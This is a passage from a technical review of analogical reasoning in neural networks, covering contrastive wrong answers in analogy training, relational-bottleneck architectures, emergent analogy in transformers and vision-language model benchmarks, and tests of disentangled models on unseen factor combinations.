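| A | 2, 4, 6 | OR: every level found in either panel |
| B | 6, 8 | Progression: each line two levels darker |
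| C | 4 | AND: only the level found in both panels |
| D | 2, 6 | XOR: the levels found in exactly one panel |

Each of the four candidates completes some relation in the target row. Only the source row shows that the relation is progression, so the answer is B. Hill and colleagues call training on such choices "learning analogies by contrasting". In ordinary training, the wrong answers have random values from the target domain, such as lines with levels 1 and 9. B would then probably be the only candidate that completes any relation, and a network could select it without using the source row.

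The best score under the contrastive loss, which here reflects how much more common a candidate is as a right answer than as a wrong one, makes this precise. Suppose that the four relations are equally common and that the target domain allows $M$ different answer panels. For a network that ignores the source, each of the four completions is right with probability $1/4$. If wrong answers are random, any particular panel turns up as a given wrong answer with probability of about $1/M$, so the ratio for each completion is

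$$\frac{1/4}{1/M} = \frac{M}{4},$$

and for every other panel it is zero. When $M$ is large, this is nearly always enough to pick out the right answer. If the wrong answers are the other completions, the ratio is 1 for all four candidates, and a network that ignores the source can only guess.

### Results on the hard questions

The model was small, with a four-layer convolutional network that encoded each panel separately and a recurrent network with 64 hidden units that processed the five given panels and one candidate to produce a score. Hill and colleagues trained it on 600,000 problems and tested it on 100,000 others. The table gives accuracy in per cent on test questions with contrasting answers, where guessing would yield 25.

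| What is new in the test | Trained with contrasting answers | Trained with random answers |
|---|---|---|
| The pairing of source and target domain | 83 | 58 |
| The target domain itself | about 80 | about 60 |
| Values between those seen in training (interpolation) | 93 | 45 |
| Values beyond those seen in training (extrapolation) | 62 | 43 |

For the first test, they withheld seven of the 49 possible pairings, so the network had trained on both domains in each pairing but had never related them in that order. For the second, they removed line type and shape colour from training altogether. They withheld every other value for the interpolation test and the upper half of the range for the extrapolation test.

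The paper's appendix reports somewhat different numbers, with 87 against 48 per cent for new pairings and 76 to 78 against 45 to 50 per cent for unseen domains. These gaps are larger than in the main text, so the discrepancy doesn't weaken the conclusion. The main text also attributes the 62 per cent on extrapolation to a network trained on both kinds of question, whereas the appendix attributes it to training with contrasting answers alone and reports 56 per cent for the mixture.

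The contrast-trained network did worse than the ordinary one on test questions with random wrong answers, a result that the main text plays down. The appendix shows that it scored 65 per cent on interpolation and 70 per cent on new pairings, while the ordinary network scored 89 and 82 per cent. A likely reason is that its training included no candidates that fit no relation, so it had not learned to reject them. Training on both kinds of question removed most of this deficit and kept nearly all of the gain on the hard questions, except on extrapolation.

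### Hiding the source

To test whether the networks trained with random wrong answers made analogies at all, Hill and colleagues trained a network that saw only the target row and the candidates. It reached 97 per cent accuracy with random wrong answers, so a high score on such questions is no evidence of analogy. With contrasting answers it reached 32 per cent, slightly above guessing.

Researchers later found a similar flaw in RAVEN, a popular set of computer-generated matrices. Each wrong answer in RAVEN differs from the right answer in one attribute, so the right answer has the most typical combination of attributes. *Automatic Item Generation of Figural Analogy Problems* (2022), a review, reports that models trained on the candidate answers alone outscored the same models trained on complete puzzles. Scoring each candidate separately, as WReN does, prevents this shortcut but not the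 one that Hill and colleagues found, which needs only the target row and a single candidate.

The choice of wrong answers matters just as much when testing a trained model. In *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025) tested their network on analogies between photographs. It chose the right answer 92 per cent of the time when the wrong answers were random and about 70 per cent when they were difficult.

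In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of tempting alternative. They showed vision-language models two examples with a common pattern, such as small-large-small, and asked which of two further pictures belonged with them. One picture kept the pattern with new objects, and the other reused the same objects but broke the pattern. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.4 always chose the picture that kept the pattern, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini did so in only 32 per cent of trials. Models that look equally competent on easier questions can therefore differ widely in how they match pictures.

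### Other architectures and the hidden states

The benefit extended beyond the recurrent network. Hill and colleagues repeated the test on new pairings with three other networks, using equal numbers of questions with contrasting and random answers. Two were versions of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and the third was WReN, the network from the matrix-puzzle experiments. The table gives mean accuracy over ten runs in per cent, with the standard deviation in brackets.

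| Network | Trained with contrasting answers | Trained with random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 90 (1) | 79 (9) |
| ResNet-50, all candidates at once | 82 (2) | 77 (10) |
| ResNet-50, one candidate at a time | 89 (1) | 75 (14) |
| WReN | 95 (2) | 72 (21) |

WReN was the best network with contrasting answers and the worst without them. The standard deviations are as telling as the means. With random answers, some runs found a solution that generalised and others did not, although the training data were of the same kind. Contrasting answers made the good solution reliable. (The recurrent network's scores are higher than the appendix would suggest. Averaging its scores there over the two kinds of question gives about 79 and 65 per cent.)

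Hill and colleagues also examined the 64 hidden units of the recurrent network just before it read the candidate. Problems with the same relation produced similar states even when their domains differed. The mean distance was 5.2 between clusters for different relations and 1.8 between clusters for different domains. The network trained with random answers showed nearly the same pattern, with distances of 4.4 and 2.0. All four distances have standard deviations of about 2. Contrasting answers therefore did not create the grouping by relation, though they may have sharpened it. The analysis used the state after five panels, so it does not show whether the codes of single panels separated colour from size.

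### Finding good wrong answers without knowing the rules

The main objection to the method is that someone has to construct the wrong answers. To write the OR completion of a row of lines, a programmer must know that line colour is a factor, which values it takes and which relations the problems use. Causal representation learning is meant to extract this information from data, so the method might seem to move the problem from the network to the person who prepares the questions.

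In reply, Hill and colleagues built a second task in which the network could help choose the wrong answer options. Its items are lists of whole numbers, and each position in the list acts as a domain. The relations are six functions of a set of numbers, including the minimum, the maximum, the sum and the range. For example, if the source values are 2, 5 and 9 and the answer is 2, the function is the minimum. If the target values, in another position, are 5, 7 and 8, the correct answer is then 5. Contrasting wrong answers would be 8 (the maximum), 20 (the sum) and 3 (the range). The test used pairings of positions that were not in the training data, and the wrong answers in the test always came from the other functions.

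| Source of the wrong answers in training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Other functions applied to the target, by hand | 89% |
| The most confusing of many random answers | 77% |
| The same, without any that happened to fit a function | 43% |
| A second network that proposes confusing answers | 62% |
| Random answers | 25% |

The second method needs no knowledge of the functions, because the network scores a batch of random answers and learns only from the wrong ones it rates highest. However, the third row shows that it worked largely because random whole numbers sometimes equal the sum or the maximum. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that random pixels would almost never form a plausible panel.

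The proposal network is therefore the more interesting reply. It learns to produce answers that the first network scores highly, while the first network learns to reject them. It receives only the target values, not the source, so it can't determine which function is right. A good strategy is to propose an answer that would be right under some function, which is what a contrasting answer is. Its 62 per cent is well above chance but well below the 89 per cent for answers made by hand.

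This only partly answers the objection. The method no longer requires knowledge of the relations, but the input lists the factors as separate numbers and fills all unused positions with zeros, which makes it easy for the network to identify the factor that matters. Hill and colleagues chose this design to remove any difficulty in perception. Their experiments do not show that a network can generate useful wrong answers when it must also extract the factors from pixels.

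### How this differs from contrasting views

Methods that contrast views or relations can use the same loss, but they compare different things. In the theorems on paired views, the score has to match the distance between the factors of two scenes, which forces the codes to reproduce the geometry of the factors. In the analogy task, the score depends on six panels together, and the right answer does not have to resemble any source panel. The network must extract enough from each panel to tell the relations apart, but it does not have to give each factor its own coordinate, and no theorem guarantees that it will recover the factors.

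InfoNCE usually draws negative examples at random, but Hill and colleagues also select them so that the easiest cue, whether a candidate fits the target row at all, no longer helps. Zaliaduonis and colleagues use the same logic for factors that never vary within pairs. They draw random candidates that share the fixed factor, so the network can't rely on it to pick out the right one.

Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, connected relational comparison more directly to disentanglement. Their network encoded two pictures with the same encoder and output the distance between the codes. They trained it to reproduce the true distance between the pictures' factors, which were the size and brightness of a shape. It learned faster than an ordinary network that had to learn how to compare the two codes, and it generalised sooner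 to values outside the training range. Size and brightness varied along perpendicular directions in its code.

Perfect training would guarantee this result, because a map that preserves all Euclidean distances can only rotate, reflect and shift. As in the theorems on views, the remaining rotation means that the perpendicular directions may not line up with the coordinate axes. Training also needs strong supervision, since a person must know the factors to compute the distances between them.

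In a second experiment, Campbell and Cohen compared their relational network with SimCLR, a standard method that contrasts augmented views, on finding the odd one out among six quadrilaterals. A linear regression on the relational network's code explained 89 per cent of the variation in how regular a shape was, compared with 68 per cent for SimCLR. SimCLR's code was better for naming the type of shape, with 92 per cent accuracy against 86. The relational network's errors resembled those of humans, while SimCLR's resembled those of baboons. The comparison suggests that the two kinds of contrast preserve different information, and that a code can be better for classification but worse for comparing properties.

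### What later networks added

The puzzles of Hill and colleagues became a benchmark, and extrapolation was the weakest result. *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation* (Webb, Dulberg and colleagues, 2020) improved it with a simple step called temporal context normalisation, which takes each coordinate of the code, subtracts its mean over the panels of a row and divides by the standard deviation. The sizes 2, 3 and 4 then become $-1.22$, $0$ and $1.22$, and so do 7, 8 and 9. A network that has learned progression from small shapes can therefore recognise it in large ones. Applying this step separately to the source and target rows raised accuracy from 62 to 74 per cent. Applying it to the whole problem at once gave only 68 per cent, so the method works better when it is given which panels belong together.

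This normalisation works without disentangled coordinates if only one factor changes along the row. If the code is linear in the factors, every coordinate that responds to the changing factor then shows the same normalised pattern, apart from its sign, even if it mixes several factors. If a coordinate instead stored the cube of the size, the pattern would differ between small and large shapes. Webb and colleagues found that training with the normalisation encouraged codes that mirrored the linear structure of the factors.

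Their own benchmark places test objects increasingly far from the training range. Each problem has seven possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 14 per cent of the time. With normalisation, accuracy fell from 99 per cent in the training region to 77 per cent in the next region and 62 per cent in the most distant one. Without it, accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 24 and then 17 per cent.

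Małkiński and Mańdziuk compared several methods, all trained with contrasting answers, on the puzzles of Hill and colleagues. Neural Structure Mapping, from 2022, separates perception from reasoning, and PredRNet, from 2023, imitates prediction and matching. Małkiński and Mańdziuk's own network, PoNG, processes groups of panels in parallel and also learns from labels that name the rule. Accuracy is in per cent.

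| Method | New pairing | Unseen line type | Unseen shape colour | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues | 87 | 76 | 78 | 93 | 62 |
| Neural Structure Mapping | 88 | 79 | 78 | 93 | 74 |
| PredRNet | 96 | 82 | 80 | 97 | 72 |
| PoNG | 98 | 78 | 81 | 98 | 68 |

By 2025, new pairings and interpolation were nearly solved, but accuracy on unseen domains had risen by at most six points. On extrapolation, no method in the comparison had beaten the 74 per cent that normalisation achieved in 2020. Well-chosen wrong answers and better networks seem to help mostly with recombining familiar material. Unseen domains remain difficult, perhaps because nothing in training led the encoder to represent them.

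### The relational bottleneck

Another line of work builds the restriction to relations into the network itself. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, use the term "relational bottleneck" for any mechanism that lets only relations between objects pass from perception to reasoning. If the objects are $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and $\phi$ is an encoder, the reasoning part might receive only the products

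$$r(x_i, x_j) = \langle \phi(x_i), \phi(x_j) \rangle .$$

Take the sequence cat, dog, cat, and suppose the codes of the two animals have length 1 and are perpendicular. The table of products is then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the codes for planes and cars are also perpendicular and of length 1, the sequence plane, car, plane gives the same table. A network that has learned the pattern from animals will recognise it in vehicles, because it receives no information about which objects are in the sequence. WReN's comparison network, by contrast, receives both codes in full, so it can memorise features of the training objects.

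*Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) introduced an early model of this kind, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network. The model stores each picture's code in a memory, next to a label that a separate controller network generates. When a new picture arrives, the model compares its code with the stored codes and passes only the labels of similar pictures to the controller. These labels therefore behave like the variables A and B in the pattern ABA.

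Webb, Sinha and Cohen tested it on four tasks with pictures of 100 written characters. In the hardest versions, they withheld 95 characters from training (98 in the task of judging whether two pictures were the same) and tested on the withheld ones. The model scored at least 95 per cent on all four tasks, even when only a few hundred training problems were possible. None of the six other networks, including a transformer and the Relation Net on which WReN is based, generalised in the hardest versions. All the models used temporal context normalisation and generalised much less well without it.

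*On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (2022) introduced CoRelNet, a simpler model that has no memory and passes the table of products directly to a second network. It generalised more robustly than the earlier model. A third model, the Abstractor, builds the bottleneck into a transformer's attention. It can represent relations that depend on order, such as "greater than", and several relations at once, whereas the first two models, as originally proposed, compare objects along a single dimension.

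A relational bottleneck does not require a disentangled code, because the products stay the same when all the codes rotate together. Some separation is still necessary if the relation concerns only one factor. The product of two whole codes mixes similarity in colour with similarity in size, so a network that judges colour alone must first project the codes onto the colour direction. A learned linear projection can do that for any code that is linear in the factors. Relational models therefore seem to need recovery up to a linear map, which contrastive theorems most readily provide, rather than component-wise recovery.

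### Architecture or data?

Hill and colleagues argued that the choice of data matters more than an elaborate architecture, and later work on language models gives them some support. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that Llama3-70B, an ordinary transformer, had developed components that behave much like the Abstractor's relational attention without having them built in.

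In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks to complete sequences of arbitrary tokens that follow the pattern ABA or ABB. Taylor Webb also led the work on the relational bottleneck. To test whether a network represented the pattern itself, they replaced its average internal activity for one pattern with its average for the other and measured how often its answer switched to match. This rate was near zero after training on 200 different examples and 100 per cent after training on 100,000.

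Biased data produced a shortcut much like the one in the source-blind experiment. When each token always played the same role in training, A or B, a network could learn the roles without learning the pattern. Accuracy on similar data stayed near the maximum, but the switching rate fell from 98 per cent to almost zero. Such networks also failed when the test reversed the roles if the vocabulary had only 100 tokens, but with a large vocabulary they passed this test at every level of bias.

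Architecture mattered much less. A plain network without attention reached a switching rate of 100 per cent when trained with 10,000 different tokens, though it took about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. Networks can therefore learn such patterns without products between codes. But these networks trained on millions of sequences, while the Emergent Symbol Binding Network learned from a few hundred problems, so the advantage of a bottleneck may be that it reduces the data needed. Li and Webb's networks also received ready-made tokens, so they never had to find an object or an attribute in an image.

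## How transformers and vision-language models solve analogies without a causal objective

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. This objective does not require them to learn separate factors or causal relations, and it does not include the carefully chosen wrong answers used in training that contrasts relations. Language models still solve many analogies. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind these models, on an artificial task to find out when and how this ability develops.

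### Two sets with the same relations

The task has two sets of entities, say $a, b, c$ and their counterparts $a', b', c'$. Within the first set, every ordered pair has a randomly chosen relation, and the second set copies these relations. If relation 17 leads from $a$ to $b$, it also leads from $a'$ to $b'$. Entities and relations are arbitrary symbols, so similarity of meaning can't help the network. It learns three kinds of facts:

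| Kind of fact | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single relation | $a$, relation 17 | $b$ |
| Composition | $a$, relation 17, relation 42 | $c$, if relation 42 leads from $b$ to $c$ |
| Analogy | $a$, $f$ | $a'$ |

The symbol $f$ stands for the mapping between the sets, known as a functor in category theory. Minegishi and colleagues withheld some compositions and analogies for testing. If the analogy from $c$ to $c'$ is withheld, the network has seen $c$ and $c'$ only within their own sets and has to infer from their relations that they play the same role.

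The default setup used ten entities in each set and 10,000 possible relations, and withheld a tenth of the compositions and analogies. With only ten analogies, each run tested a single withheld pair, which is very little evidence. The results are averages over three runs.

Ten entities form 90 ordered pairs, so with 10,000 possible relations, hardly any relation occurs twice within a set. Relation 17 is therefore an almost unique label that links $a$ to $a'$ and $b$ to $b'$.

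### Analogy comes last

The network first memorised the training facts, then learned to compose relations, and only later solved the withheld analogies. Adding entities considerably lengthened the delay between composition and analogy. With only 100 possible relations, the network never learned the analogies, presumably because the tags became ambiguous. With 1,000, it sometimes learned them and then lost the ability as it continued to fit the training data. It also failed to solve the analogies when 90 per cent of the pairs were withheld or when too many of the single-relation facts were missing, although it could still compose relations in the latter case.

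Training settings also affected analogy learning. Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero, sped it up at strengths of 0.01 and 0.1 but prevented it at 1, although networks still learned composition at that strength. Networks of width 64 almost never learned the analogies. Those of width 128 and 256 learned them more often, but learning became harder again at 512. Deeper networks also did worse at first, partly because of the learning rate, and did well once Minegishi and colleagues adjusted it. They tested this adjustment only for depth, so the difficulty at width 512 may have a similar cause.

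Composition may be robust and analogy fragile partly because of how the task is designed. If relation 42 occurs only once in each set, it alone narrows the answer to $c$ or $c'$, and the starting entity identifies the set. A network could therefore answer most composition questions without working out the intermediate step.

### Alignment, then addition

The network stores a learned vector for each symbol, its embedding. During training, the embeddings of the two sets gradually took on the same shape, with counterparts close together. Minegishi and colleagues measured this with the Dirichlet energy,

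$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $h_i$ is the embedding of entity $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are counterparts and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when counterparts are close.

The network then applies the mapping. Its attention mechanism, which lets one position in a sequence read from another, copies information about the source entity to the position of $f$. The network adds this to the vector for $f$, so that

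$$e_{\text{target}} \approx e_{\text{source}} + f .$$

A two-dimensional example shows why both steps are necessary. Let $a = (0, 0)$, $b = (2, 1)$ and $c = (1, 3)$, and suppose training includes the analogies for $a$ and $b$ but not for $c$. The table gives three possible arrangements of the second set. The energy includes each pair once.

| Arrangement | $a'$ | $b'$ | $c'$ | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
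| Not aligned | $(3, 1)$ | $(0, 2)$ | $(1, -1)$ | 10 + 5 + 16 = 31 |
| Aligned | $(1, -1)$ | $(3, 0)$ | $(2, 2)$ | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| Close but not parallel | $(1, -1)$ | $(1, 2)$ | $(2, 4)$ | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |

In the aligned arrangement, both training pairs give $f = (1, -1)$. Adding this to $c$ gives $(2, 2)$, which is $c'$. The network never trained on this pair, but the shared relations place $c'$ relative to $a'$ just as $c$ is placed relative to $a$. In the first arrangement, the average step from the two training pairs is $(0.5, 1)$. Adding this to $c$ gives $(1.5, 4)$, and the nearest member of the second set is $b'$, which is the wrong answer.

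The third arrangement has the same low energy as the second, but its steps point in different directions. The average step is $(0, 0)$, and the answer is again $b'$, so low energy is not enough to solve the analogy. The energy also should not fall to zero, because counterparts would then coincide and the network could not distinguish them.

The second measurement, of how closely the step from source to target points in the direction of $f$, is therefore at least as important. It rose together with accuracy on the analogies, whereas the energy had already fallen substantially by then. The energy rose again when the network with 1,000 relations lost its ability to solve analogies. These results fit the proposed mechanism, but Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mostly correlational. A stronger test would distort the embeddings and check whether the network then fails at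 the analogies.

The task also gives the network an explicit symbol for the mapping, which real analogies rarely have. Without this symbol, the network still learned some analogies, but its accuracy levelled off at a lower point. Accuracy also fell steadily as the experimenters replaced more of the copied relations with random ones, so that the two sets no longer matched exactly.

### Similar signs in language models

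Minegishi and colleagues looked for the same mechanism in pretrained models by giving Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google, a small symbolic puzzle. Entity 1 has relation $a$ to entity 2 and relation $b$ to entity 3. Entity 6 has relation $a$ to entity 4 and relation $b$ to entity 7. If 1 corresponds to 6, what does 3 correspond to? The version with 2 billion parameters gave the right answer, 7, a probability of 0.74, but this depended on the notation. When they removed the markers around the entity numbers, the probability fell to 0.09 and 6 became more probable than 7.

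In the successful version, the energy between counterparts fell in the later layers, and the probability of the right answer rose at about the same point. The alignment that took many training steps to develop in the small transformer thus appeared within a single pass through the layers. Llama models showed the same pattern, as did a larger Gemma 2 on 868 analogy questions in ordinary language. This is weaker evidence than the experiments on the small transformer, because many things change in the late layers of a language model.

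Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, proved that training can produce a related kind of alignment. Suppose a simplified transformer learns that two animals both have feathers and that one of them is a bird. Under certain conditions, training gives the two animals nearly parallel internal vectors, so the network also classifies the other animal as a bird. The network transfers the new property this way when it learns the similarity first. If it learns the properties first, it can fit all the training facts without transferring anything. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed qualitatively with these results.

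This is a weaker form of analogy than Gentner's, because the two animals share an attribute and not just a relation. It also needs no vector like $f$, since the network treats similar entities alike. Xu and colleagues also showed that composing two relations can be a special case of this transfer, if the training data explicitly link the intermediate entity to itself. Composition and analogy may therefore be less distinct than the experiments of Minegishi and colleagues suggest.

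### Comparison with a disentangled code

In the aligned arrangement, an entity's vector is the sum of two parts, one for its role and one for its set. Changing from one set to another while keeping the role therefore adds the same vector, whatever the role. This code separates role from set without a causal objective or a label for the role.

But this separation is linear and need not be component-wise. In the example, the vector $f = (1, -1)$ has nonzero components on both axes, so neither coordinate alone represents the set. Rotating all the vectors together would preserve the energy and the angle between $f$ and the step from source to target, so recovery up to a linear map is enough here, as it is for vector arithmetic in general.

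Identifiability can also be studied without assuming that hidden factors generated the data. *All or None* (2024) defines linear properties directly on the vectors of a next-token predictor and examines which of them hold in every model that represents the same distribution of text. If parallel structure holds in all of these models, it is not an accident of one training run, but this would not show that its directions correspond to causes.

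Like Li and Webb's experiments, the task supplies the entities as symbols, so it leaves out the hardest part of causal representation learning, which is finding the factors in raw data.

### Language models on unfamiliar alphabets

Researchers have disputed since 2023 whether language models solve analogies by reasoning or by recalling similar examples. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) recount the exchange in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or exceeded people on several kinds of analogy, including letter-string puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then reordered the alphabet, and the accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-4 dropped sharply while people's accuracy stayed high. In 2025 Webb and colleagues replied that models did better on such puzzles if they could run code for operations such as counting.

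Long and colleagues tested five newer models on a scrambled alphabet. If the alphabet begins m, q, a, t, z, changing "m q a" to "m q t" replaces the last letter with its successor, and the model must apply the same rule to other letters. When the step was one letter, GPT-5.4 solved 99 per cent of the puzzles, Kimi-K3 91 per cent and GLM-5.3 59 per cent. When it was two letters, they solved 97, 85 and 30 per cent, compared with 51.5 per cent for people in the earlier study by Webb and colleagues. An unfamiliar alphabet is no longer an obstacle for the best models. However, the experiment used only one scrambled alphabet, and it does not show whether the models add vectors, reason in words or do both.

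More distant analogies are harder. In *ARCANA*, Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) built 200 grid puzzles whose rules come from everyday objects and physical processes, such as ice that melts when it touches hot water. The language models they tested did clearly worse than undergraduates.

### Word analogies tested on pictures

Word embeddings made analogies by vector addition famous, with "king" minus "man" plus "woman" landing near "queen". In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether image encoders have the same structure. They took a well-known set of word analogies, downloaded about five to ten pictures for each concept, and averaged an encoder's codes for each concept's pictures. Their dataset, VisLingA, has 15,455 analogies among 746 concepts. For an analogy "A is to B as C is to D", they computed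 $B - A + C$ and checked whether D was among the ten nearest concepts.

All the text encoders succeeded in more than 75 per cent of cases and all the image encoders in less than 45 per cent. Random guessing would succeed in about 1 per cent, so image encoders may still have much of this structure. The comparison also favours text, because the analogies were originally written for words. "Paris is to France as London is to the UK" depends on a fact that photographs of the four places do not show. Gideoni and colleagues also suggest that countries, cities and abstract concepts are hard to capture in pictures. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well image encoders represent visual factors such as colour and size.

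They use it mainly to argue that no linear map can translate exactly between image codes and text codes, since such a map would have to preserve every analogy. A further experiment shows a practical consequence, which is that joining two models that each represent a concept well does not guarantee that the combined model will recognise it. They connected a pretrained image encoder to a pretrained language model and trained the combination on captioned pictures, leaving out everything about a few concepts that both parts already knew. The combined 7-billion-parameter model recognised these concepts in 21.5 per cent of test pictures, compared with 87.3 per cent after training on the full data.

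However, poor alignment between the two kinds of code does not seem to explain failures at visual analogy. Among 37 vision-language models that differed only in their image encoders, those with better-aligned codes did better on four tests of common visual errors. But alignment had almost no correlation with performance on Bongard problems, in which the solver must find the relation that distinguishes two groups of shapes.

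### Transferring a change between photographs

Li, Chickering and colleagues (2026) test analogies with purely visual relations in *VISANALOG*. They applied the same edits to two photographs, A and C, to produce B and D. The edits include rotating or flipping the picture, shifting its hues and swapping two of its quarters. A model sees A, B and C and answers a multiple-choice question about D, for instance about the colour and position of the writing on an aircraft. The benchmark has 617 questions, each involving one to four edits.

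OpenAI's o3 answered 77 per cent of the one-edit questions correctly but only 31 per cent of the four-edit questions, where guessing would give 25 per cent. People scored between 90 and 100 per cent, though on only ten questions for each number of edits. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, so the paper's method for locating errors is a more lasting contribution than its scores. Li and colleagues also told two models exactly which edits turned A into B, and in a third condition showed them D itself. The table gives the accuracy of one of these models, InternVL3.5-38B, in per cent.

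| What the model receives | One edit | Two edits | Three edits | Four edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 51 | 32 | 22 | 27 |
| C and a list of the edits | 71 | 70 | 62 | 53 |
| D itself | 81 | 79 | 78 | 80 |

The model could read the relevant details from D about equally well in every column. Most of its errors on two and three edits came from failing to identify what had changed between A and B. Applying known edits became a serious problem only with longer sequences. However, Li and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of two other open models could answer from D, so the bottom row may look better than it would on unfiltered questions.

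Finding a relation also competes with the easier strategy of matching objects. Minegishi and colleagues studied pictures with patterns such as small-large-small and found that the early layers of vision-language models grouped the pictures by their objects and the late layers by their relations. They also intervened on the models, which provides causal evidence of a kind that the study of embeddings lacks. By replacing the activity of individual attention heads, the units that pass information between positions, they could push the model's answer towards an object match or a relational match. Disabling the heads that favoured relations also harmed performance on a separate set of grid puzzles more than disabling random heads did.

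Step-by-step reasoning more than doubled GPT-5.4-mini's share of relational choices, to 83 per cent, and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 43 to 100 per cent. In the open models whose internal activity could be examined, this reasoning did not depend on the relational heads. A model may therefore have more than one way to solve the same analogy.

Slight random variation in the objects' colours and sizes lowered the share of relational choices, even though it was too small to turn a red object blue or a small one large. The effect was strongest in smaller models, and in one of them the share fell from about 75 to 50 per cent. Cleaner factors should therefore help such models, even if they do not determine which kind of match a model prefers.

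### Correct descriptions and wrong answers

If good factors were enough for analogy, a model that correctly identified everything relevant in a puzzle should solve it. *VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) came close to testing this with 1,391 puzzles like those in intelligence tests, including matrices, sequences and rotated figures. Some use abstract shapes and others natural images. GPT-5.6 Sol was the best model on the abstract puzzles, averaging 71 per cent, while people scored 90 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best on the natural ones, averaging 78 per cent, while people scored 98 per cent. Newer models also struggle with some visual tasks. In *Visual Cipher Bench* (2026), a set of 40 long visual puzzles, GPT-6 Astra did best with 27 per cent.

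For 209 of the natural-image puzzles, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked five models to describe the pictures before answering. Another model compared each description with a human-checked reference that did not reveal the rule. The table gives percentages, with the last column calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Descriptions judged correct | Right answers after a correct description | Right answers after a faulty description |
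|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 12 | 52 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 62 | 69 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 91 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86 | 91 | 90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85 | 88 | 88 |

Even the three strongest models chose the wrong answer for 9 to 12 per cent of the puzzles in which they had correctly listed the relevant objects and attributes. The weaker models failed much more often after a correct description. This appears to contradict the view that good factors are enough.

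The last column complicates this reading. The older models usually answered wrongly when their description was faulty, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were about as accurate with a faulty description as with a correct one. Some descriptions marked as faulty may have been adequate, since the judging model disagreed with human annotators on 6 to 8 per cent of these two models' descriptions. The newest models may also use visual information that they do not write down, or solve the puzzle before they describe it. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues therefore warn against treating a description as the model's internal representation. Whether a description is correct or faulty does not prove whether the right factors were available where the model needed them.

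A second experiment avoids part of this problem by giving the models a verified description along with the picture. This raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on sequences from 38 to 67 per cent, so missing visual information had clearly caused some of its errors. GPT-4o gained only 2 to 6 points and still missed roughly 10 to 17 per cent of the puzzles, depending on the type. The relevant factors were in the input, so the remaining errors must have come from how the models used them. This suggests that better factors help a model that perceives poorly but do not supply the rule that connects them. However, the experiment did not include the two newest models, and a written list of attributes is a different format from a disentangled code.

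These results also come from puzzles that words can describe completely. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues left out rotated figures and three-dimensional objects because a description would either lose too much detail or give away the answer. On rotated figures in natural images, o3 improved from 40 to 92 per cent when it could run code to crop, rotate and otherwise process the pictures. Running code also gave the model extra computation, so we cannot attribute the gain to better perception alone.

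## Unseen combinations of familiar factors: tests of disentangled models

The matrix-puzzle study used the same pictures in training and testing, so it could not show whether disentangled factors help with new scenes. A more direct test leaves some combinations of factors out of the training pictures. A model that stores shape and position separately should handle a square on the right if its training pictures included squares on the left and other shapes on the right.

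### Three degrees of novelty

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) graded such tests by how much each one left out of training. The examples in the table come from dSprites, whose pictures vary in shape, scale, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position.

| Test | Missing from training | Still in training |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination to element | Small ellipses in one corner, rotated by 120 to 240 degrees | The same ellipses at other rotations or in nearby positions, and everything else |
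| Recombination to range | All squares in the right half, whatever their size, rotation and height | Squares on the left, ellipses and hearts on the right |
| Extrapolation | All shapes in the right half | All shapes on the left |

Dividing each factor's values into three groups gives 243 combinations, and the first test removes one of them. The second removes a sixth of all pictures, and the third removes half.

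Montero and colleagues trained six variational autoencoders on dSprites and 3dshapes, with varying pressure towards disentanglement, and tested whether they could reconstruct the pictures left out of training. They also trained a decoder on its own, giving it the true factor values, which form a perfectly disentangled code.

Every model passed the first test and failed the other two, regardless of how disentangled it was. When the image should have contained a square on the right, the entangled models tended to draw a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew a familiar shape there, such as an ellipse. An ellipse there is the closest match available in pixels, because it overlaps heavily with the missing square, whereas a square on the left does not overlap with it at all. Models can pass the first test by interpolating between nearly identical pictures that remain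 in the training set.

The decoder given the perfect code had a lower reconstruction error than the autoencoders, but it could not generate images of the missing combinations either. Imperfect recovery of the factors therefore cannot fully explain this failure.

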